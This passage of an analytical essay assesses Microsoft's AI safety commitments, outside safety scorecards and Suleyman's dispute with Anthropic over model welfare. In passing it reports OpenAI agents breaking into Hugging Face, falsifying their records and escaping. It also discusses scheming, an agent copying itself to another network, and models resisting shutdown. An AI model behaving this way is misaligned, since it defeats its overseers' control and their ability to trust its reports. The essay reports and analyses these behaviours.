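Outsiders disagreed about the value of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it a positive step in many ways, though one that left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the danger.

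Microsoft does not appear to have explained publicly why it stayed out. There are at least four possible reasons:

- **It wanted stronger rules.** Nadella and Smith both called for firmer standards within two weeks. But a company can sign a weak promise and campaign for a better one, as Anthropic did. The accord would also have added to Microsoft's own rules, because its framework makes outside testing partly a matter of internal judgement and describes no board committee to review the results.
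- **Its lawyers were cautious.** The consumers had filed their lawsuit only eleven days earlier. However, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already coordinating, had at least as much to fear and signed anyway.
- **The organisers wanted only frontier developers.** Nvidia is mainly a chip supplier, though, and it signed.
- **It had too little time.** Zuckerberg sent round the draft shortly before the lunch, and a large company may need longer to review a public commitment. This could explain why Microsoft did not sign that day, but not why it would stay out for months.

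The first and last explanations seem the most plausible, and both could be true. Whatever the reason, Microsoft could have joined its main rivals in a common safety commitment but did not.

It is unclear whether Microsoft has since joined the accord or the standards body. *Responsible AI*, Microsoft's list of policy posts on the subject, has no entry about either up to 27 October. The standards body may not open until 2027, so Microsoft could still become a founding member.

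### What Microsoft asked for instead

In October, Smith told the BBC that governments should require companies to file incident reports, notify victims when rogue agents break into their systems, and provide an "emergency brake" to halt harmful activity, according to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules* (Sunil, 2026). He complained that a washing machine or a carton of milk was subject to more safety rules than AI. *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that he said industry and governments must "act with urgency" on the eve of an international AI summit in Dublin.

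Nadella also wrote that developers should assume a model is compromised and "contain it from the start". He called for common standards for containment technology. Sunil read Nadella's post as a rebuff to Trump's preference for self-regulation. If so, writing it took some courage, since Microsoft has large government contracts.

These proposals are stricter than the accord in one important respect, because a regulator could punish a company for failing to report an incident. But they are weaker than the licence Microsoft proposed in 2023, because a company could file every report and install every brake and still train a model of any size. As Microsoft has moved closer to the frontier, its public proposals have shifted from limits on development towards limits on deployed systems. Microsoft's ambitions may not be the cause, since other things also changed in those years, including the government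 in Washington.

In November, Microsoft launched an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organisations. AiSeek's *Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations* (2026) names Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars among them. The partners plan to develop common ways to document and check AI systems, beginning with more work on NIST's standards for agents. The named partners are mostly companies that buy and use AI, so the initiative may affect what customers demand more than what rival laboratories train.

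### Did Microsoft change what others did?

Showing that Microsoft raised the industry's standards would require a case in which it acted first, others followed, and they would not have done so otherwise. The order of events is the easiest part to check.

| Episode | Who moved first | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of powerful models, May 2023 | Altman, nine days before Microsoft | Congress passed no licensing law |
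| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Microsoft and three others together | Joint work on safety research and tests |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The host governments and 16 companies | Microsoft wrote its framework |
| Government testing before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to testing in 2026 |
| Classroom standards, September 2026 | Microsoft and the teachers' union | OpenAI and Anthropic said they were in similar talks |
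| Permanent access for evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic | Suleyman listed the obstacles and made no known offer of equal access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Meta | Six companies signed, without Microsoft |

Microsoft usually joined efforts that others had started or that several companies launched together. Joining can still help, since a test is more valuable when every large developer uses it than when only two do, and governments may find a promise more credible if Microsoft has signed it. But this is weaker influence than the responsible-incumbent argument requires.

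Even the classroom agreement doesn't prove that Microsoft changed its rivals' behaviour. Parents and teachers were already alarmed, New York and Los Angeles had just paused student use of AI for a year, and the union could have approached every company at once. The Hugging Face break-in also pressured the whole industry in the autumn. When several companies change course after the same shock, the timing doesn't show that one persuaded the others.

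The record is also incomplete and could be missing both benefits and harms. Microsoft may have privately talked a rival out of something reckless, and neither company would have publicized it. A laboratory that shortened its safety tests because Microsoft was catching up would also have had no reason to say so. Because public promises are easier to count than competitive pressure, a list like the one above probably makes Microsoft's presence look more beneficial than it is.

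### A seat at the table

Microsoft's defenders can reply, with some evidence, that a company outside the frontier has no say in how others build AI. Fortune (2023) reported that the White House left Zuckerberg out of a May 2023 meeting with AI executives because, an official explained, it was concentrating on companies "currently leading in the space". Two months later, Inflection, a small start-up with large models, was among the seven companies that made commitments to the president. The three companies planning the new standards body are the three leading American laboratories.

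However, Microsoft attended that May 2023 meeting while it relied on OpenAI's models, two and a half years before it formed a superintelligence team. The official added that the White House was especially interested in companies with consumer products, which Microsoft has always had. Political access mattered more than having the best model. In 2026, Zuckerberg had more influence over the accord than anyone else because he sat beside the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and knew Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who helped gather support for the draft.

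Training its own models has given Microsoft a kind of influence it could not have had otherwise. When OpenAI proposed that laboratories compare their base models by how well they predict text, Suleyman published Microsoft's scores the same day. If other laboratories do the same, outsiders will see more clearly how fast AI is improving. But Microsoft could support such comparisons with models somewhat behind the frontier, as it did in November, so this is a reason to train capable models but not necessarily to pursue superintelligence.

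Microsoft's other sources of influence are larger. It rents computers to OpenAI and Anthropic, owns part of each and uses both companies' models in Copilot. It could refuse to put a model in its products until the developer had published certain test results, or require outside testing as a condition of its next computing contract. In its 2023 plan, Microsoft proposed requiring cloud providers to know which customers were using their machines for the most powerful models.

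Microsoft had a veto over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, which was probably the most power it has ever had over another frontier laboratory. The terms it announced that October mainly concerned its shareholding, intellectual property, revenue and cloud sales. The expert panel on AGI protected Microsoft's revenue as much as the public. Neither company said that Microsoft had also sought stricter safety testing.

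This leverage is limited because OpenAI can now buy computing from other suppliers and sell its products on any cloud. If Microsoft alone imposed strict conditions, OpenAI might take new work elsewhere. The conditions would be much harder to avoid if Amazon and Google imposed them too, but the three companies would then have to persuade a court that they were protecting the public and not fixing the terms of trade.

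## Outside scoring of safety pledges and the charge of safety-washing

Several groups of researchers have scored Microsoft's public safety promises. Their results help test the charge of safety-washing, which means presenting work as safer than it is, or using safety language that does not change what a company does.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes one form of safety-washing, in which a developer presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) explains that some safety scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable, so a company can report an accurate score and present it as progress on safety. It also warns that people tend to label research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Suleyman's reputation may help Microsoft in a similar way, since a superintelligence team sounds less alarming when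 the man announcing it has warned about superintelligence for years.

### Three versions of the charge

Critics who accuse a company of safety-washing may mean that its claims are false, that they are true but change nothing, or that they are sincere but also good for business. Each accusation needs different evidence.

Records usually contradict a false claim, such as a company's statement that it ran a test it had skipped. Microsoft falsely denied that its Bing trial in India used GPT-4, although its spokesman later corrected the denial and may have believed it at the time.

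A true claim that changes nothing is harder to detect than a false one, because every document supports it. A company can truthfully say that it has a pause clause and still act exactly as it would have without one. Evidence that the promise matters would be a decision it changed, such as a delayed launch or a cancelled training run. If years pass without such a decision, the promise probably has no effect, though a company that fixes problems early may never need to cancel anything.

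A sincere claim that also earns money isn't deceptive unless the company hides its commercial interest. Outsiders can't tell from ordinary behaviour whether safety or profit explains what the company does. They learn more when the two conflict, such as when a large customer wants an agent to work without the approvals Microsoft considers necessary.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

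In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (about 76 percent). The whole team settled the rest.

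Microsoft scored 73.3 percent (22 of 30 points), placing fourth behind OpenAI (83.3 percent), Anthropic (80.0) and Google (76.7). The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3. Microsoft tied for first place on protecting model weights, with two points out of three, while eleven companies got none. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17 and 22.9 percent. Only the lower one can be right, because the average can't exceed 21 percent with those eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds.

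Few companies earned certain points, and the paper names those that did, which reveals five of the eight that Microsoft missed. Its documents did not show that it

- had a programme to detect insider threats
- shared non-public information with the government
- tested its models for every kind of risk named in the commitments
- gave a trust and safety team enough resources or authority
- helped citizens understand what AI can and can't do

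No company earned the last of these points. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the information-sharing point because they agreed to let a US government institute test their models. Microsoft made a similar agreement in May 2026, so it would probably earn that point now.

These scores measure what companies published more than what they did. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the companies had promised to publish only some of this information, so Microsoft may have done useful work that earned no credit. The researchers also excluded press reports and leaks, so Microsoft could not lose points for skipping the safety review in India. And they gave credit for a helpful step even when the same company did something else that undermined it.

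The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. A company that was testing its models before it signed could earn the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. They suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making each commitment, what they did to meet it and what they would not have done otherwise. Such a report from Microsoft would be the most direct evidence of whether its promises changed its behaviour.

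### How much the frameworks promise

A company can also keep all its promises by promising very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises themselves, comparing twelve companies' frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Microsoft scored 18 percent, the same as the median. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

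| Part of risk management | Microsoft | Median | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 13% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 28% | 21% | 54% |
| Assigning and checking responsibility | 25% | 20% | 75% |

Microsoft did better than most companies at describing its safeguards and who is responsible for them, but less well at explaining how it would find risks and how much risk it would accept. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers, and all scored below 25 percent on setting a tolerance for risk. Stelling and colleagues want a company to state the probability and severity of harm it will accept, so that outsiders can see if it later accepts more. Microsoft's phrase "meaningful uplift" doesn't allow that comparison.

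The review came out before Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026. The new version would probably gain points for tracking loss of control. It also has a change log, which is relevant to Stelling and colleagues' complaint that companies weaken their frameworks without explaining why. But it might lose points because Microsoft now repeats its deep assessments less often.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company honoured it. A company that makes many ambitious promises can therefore outscore one that makes a few promises and always keeps them.

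### Company indexes

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, is much harsher. In July 2025, it gave Microsoft 3 percent, the same as xAI and ahead of only DeepSeek among seven developers. Anthropic got 27 percent, Google DeepMind 21, OpenAI 17 and Meta 5.

The scorecard concentrates on catastrophic risks. Nearly half the marks are for risk assessment and for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Microsoft got 1 percent for the first and 2 percent for the second. It got nothing for preventing misuse, preparing for extreme security threats or sharing information about risks. Its best result was 15 percent for supporting safety research, a category worth 14 percent of the total. That added 2.1 points (0.15 × 14), about three-quarters of Microsoft's overall score.

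The timing was unfavourable to Microsoft, which had not yet released even MAI-1-preview. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so the score also does not reflect the revised framework or the safety tests of MAI-Thinking-1.

The best-known current scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), leaves Microsoft out. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lowest grades, none above a D+, were for existential safety, which covers plans to control systems that match or exceed human abilities.

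The institute chose companies partly by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April. It also considered whether they were still investing in frontier models, and wanted North America, Europe and Asia all represented. Its explanation doesn't mention Microsoft, which was probably left out because it had no competitive general model in April. MAI-Thinking-1 came out on 2 June, a day before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer graded seven companies and did not include Microsoft either.

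Although Microsoft supplies AI agents to thousands of organisations, the experts did not grade its safety practices, apparently because its own models weren't good enough for it to be included.

The grades also involve a lot of judgement, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it could not assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey.

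| Assessment | What the scorers looked for | Microsoft's score | Microsoft's rank | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | 73.3% | 4th of 16 | OpenAI, 83.3% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Specific commitments in safety frameworks | 18% | Around the middle of 12 | Anthropic, 34% |
| AI Lab Watch | Work to prevent catastrophic risks | 3% | Joint 5th of 7 | Anthropic, 27% |
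| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Safety practices overall | Not graded | – | Anthropic, C+ |

Microsoft's percentages differ so widely mainly because the scorers used different standards, so its rank is more informative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ranked above Microsoft in both the White House study and AI Lab Watch. These companies would lead if Microsoft stayed out of the race, so their higher ranks are a problem for the responsible-incumbent argument. Microsoft may have lost marks because it had few models to document, but neither ranking supports the claim that it is more careful than the companies it is trying to catch.

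### The critics' case

The critics' best evidence comes from those leading companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the institute's research, gave the example of Anthropic, which once promised to pause by itself when a model crossed certain thresholds but now will only consider pausing if its competitors do too. Nong expects companies to keep taking back their promises.

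Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that people in the laboratories feel trapped, because a company that stopped alone would lose its business to competitors. He thinks only binding standards for every developer can work. Stuart Russell, one of the seven experts, says on the institute's summary page that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

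None of these three was talking about Microsoft in particular. The institute also concluded that safety rhetoric outpaces behaviour, but it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's written record on pause pledges is better than the leaders'. In February 2026 it kept its own clause word for word, with no condition that competitors must pause too. Keeping the clause has so far involved little sacrifice, because Microsoft's models were well behind the frontier.

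Few critics seem to have made a sustained case against Microsoft itself. Abhijith's article and the anonymous post on LessWrong come closest. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race* names Microsoft AI and OpenAI, and asks why companies unsure about long-term safety keep building. But several executives it quotes defend continuing. Rajesh Chhabra of the software company Acronis says stopping is unrealistic and the danger is capability without safeguards. Pavan Kushwaha, head of the security company Kratikal, says that if one developer pauses, another will carry on and the risk may grow.

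The lack of critics is only weak evidence that Microsoft's doctrine is sound, because people who study frontier laboratories had little reason to examine a company that mostly sold OpenAI's models.

Applied to Microsoft, the general argument would be that the company will probably weaken its pledges when it has a frontier model to protect, because four companies with similar pledges weakened theirs as competition increased. This is uncertain because it predicts one company's behaviour from that of four others, although they are the closest comparisons available.

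### Control that customers will pay for

Albergotti pointed out that Microsoft's doctrine serves its business customers as well as safety. Those customers now have to pay people to customise AI software, build guardrails and check the results, and Microsoft would like to sell AI that needs less of this work.

The two goals overlap only partly. Suppose an agent pays 10,000 invoices a month. At 99 percent accuracy it makes 100 mistakes, and at 99.99 percent it makes one. Customers would gladly pay for that improvement, and it makes the agent safer. But an agent that behaved perfectly until it found a way to copy itself to another network would score just as well. Customers therefore give Microsoft a strong reason to reduce common errors and a much weaker one to look for rare, deliberate failures. They also have little reason to care how Microsoft tests models it never sells.

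*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes a similar gap at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It sorted 80 safety papers the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered which kinds of research they had an incentive to do. It concluded that three kinds might progress slowly without outside funding: work on interactions between AI systems, on systems that are safe by design, and on models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. The paper didn't cover Microsoft, which may have a stronger commercial reason to study interacting agents because it sells a product for managing them.

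### Suleyman's dispute with Anthropic

Suleyman's safety concerns are harder to separate from Microsoft's commercial interests when he criticises Anthropic, because Microsoft invests in Anthropic, buys from it, supplies it and competes with it. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) attacks the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. In the constitution, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count morally, but considers the question serious enough to justify caution.

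Suleyman has three main objections. He says the reasoning is circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on these ideas and then treats Claude's uncertainty about itself as a sign that it may have an inner life. He also thinks Anthropic teaches Claude to imitate human traits, such as preferences and a sense of self, and so makes it seem to deserve protection. Finally, he argues that consciousness probably depends on biology, because living things evolved feelings that help them stay alive, and language models have no body to keep alive.

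Suleyman worries mainly about control, because a system that believes it has rights might resist people who restrict it, whether or not the belief is true. He points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and falsified their records. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed people were unfairly imprisoning them.

Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude is conscious. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* reports that Amodei has said the company does not know whether models are conscious but is open to the possibility. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* justifies the company's research programme by citing a report in which experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, said that AI systems might soon be conscious or highly agentic and might then deserve moral consideration. Anthropic also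 acted on this uncertainty in February 2026, when it interviewed a retired model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences and then gave it a blog.

Suleyman is right that Claude's statements about itself are poor evidence, since training shaped them. But the same is true of the denials of a model that Microsoft trains to say it isn't conscious. Anthropic's published case for the research relies on the experts' report as well as on what Claude says.

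His confidence about consciousness also varies. He writes flatly that AIs are not conscious, but later concedes that the science isn't settled and that consciousness "may" arise only in living systems. If the science isn't settled, some uncertainty seems reasonable, and he and Anthropic disagree mainly about how likely AI consciousness is and whether to mention it in training.

The argument about control doesn't depend on who is right about consciousness. The Hugging Face agents are only limited evidence for that argument, because OpenAI, not Anthropic, had trained them, and they escaped without any known belief in their own rights. A dangerous loss of control evidently doesn't require such a belief, though the belief could make it worse.

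The two companies also disagree about refusal. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman objects to a passage in which Anthropic says Claude should feel free to refuse to help, as a "conscientious objector". However, Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including decisions to shut Claude down. Anthropic therefore wants a model that may decline a task but won't resist being stopped. The ability to refuse could be useful if, for example, a thief with stolen passwords told an agent to delete a hospital's backups. Suleyman doubts that people could control a very capable system trained to think of itself as a conscientious objector.

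Researchers could help settle this by training two otherwise identical models, one with passages about its moral status and one without, and comparing how often each resists shutdown. A clear difference would support Suleyman's case, and the lack of one would weaken it, whether or not Claude is conscious.

Microsoft's commercial interests don't explain Suleyman's position very well. Constantin notes that in June 2026 he said Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic for its models, so he has a reason to make Claude look dangerous. But Microsoft also profits from Anthropic's success, and he held this view before MAI-Thinking-1 gave him a rival product to promote. Willison (2025) quotes him arguing in August 2025 that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a digital person". He had not softened by 1 December 2026, when EconoTimes published *Microsoft's Suleyman Says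 Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026). In it, he says Microsoft will not adopt comparable welfare measures and he would oppose them while he has his job.

Anthropic's position may also be profitable. Some customers may like a model with a personality, and a company that worries about its models' welfare can seem unusually conscientious. But if people came to accept that Claude had interests, Anthropic might have duties to Claude that would limit how it could sell the model. Suleyman's view avoids that problem for Microsoft and every other AI company.

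A better test of Suleyman's sincerity is how Microsoft treats Claude in its own products. If training of this kind could make a model impossible to control, Microsoft has a reason to give Claude less access than other models, or to ask Anthropic for a version trained differently. It appears to have announced neither. Microsoft could reply that today's Claude isn't capable enough to pose this danger, and that Copilot's permissions apply to every model. That defence is fair for now but will weaken as Anthropic's models improve.

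### Does profit show insincerity?

A company will probably keep a promise that makes money, even through bad quarters and changes of management. If Farhadi lost interest in containment, Microsoft's customers would still demand logs and permissions. But the promise may stop making money if customers come to trust their agents and find approvals a nuisance, or if a rival sells an agent that works all night without needing approval.

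Past compliance would then be a poor guide, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about safety. If either kind of company would keep a profitable promise 95 percent of the time, seeing the company keep one leaves the chance that it is sincere at 50 percent. Now suppose the promise is costly, and a sincere company would keep it 70 percent of the time but an insincere one only 10 percent. The chance that the company is sincere then rises to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10), or about 88 percent, if it keeps the promise, and falls to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.90), or 25 percent, if it breaks it.

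The same reasoning counts against critics who treat a commercial benefit as proof of bad faith. Sincere companies also like to make profitable promises, so the benefit weakens a promise as evidence of sincerity but isn't evidence that the company is insincere.

Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. That is good evidence that it cared about its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause, so a company that gives up revenue to keep one promise may still abandon another.

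Microsoft's public record contains few comparable cases. It presumably lost some revenue when it disabled some services for the Israeli military in September 2025, but after *The Guardian*'s reporting, doing nothing would also have hurt the company. In the Bing trial in India, by contrast, Microsoft did not wait for the safety board. But that was in 2022, and the trial is better evidence of the company's discipline at the time than of what it would do with a superintelligence.
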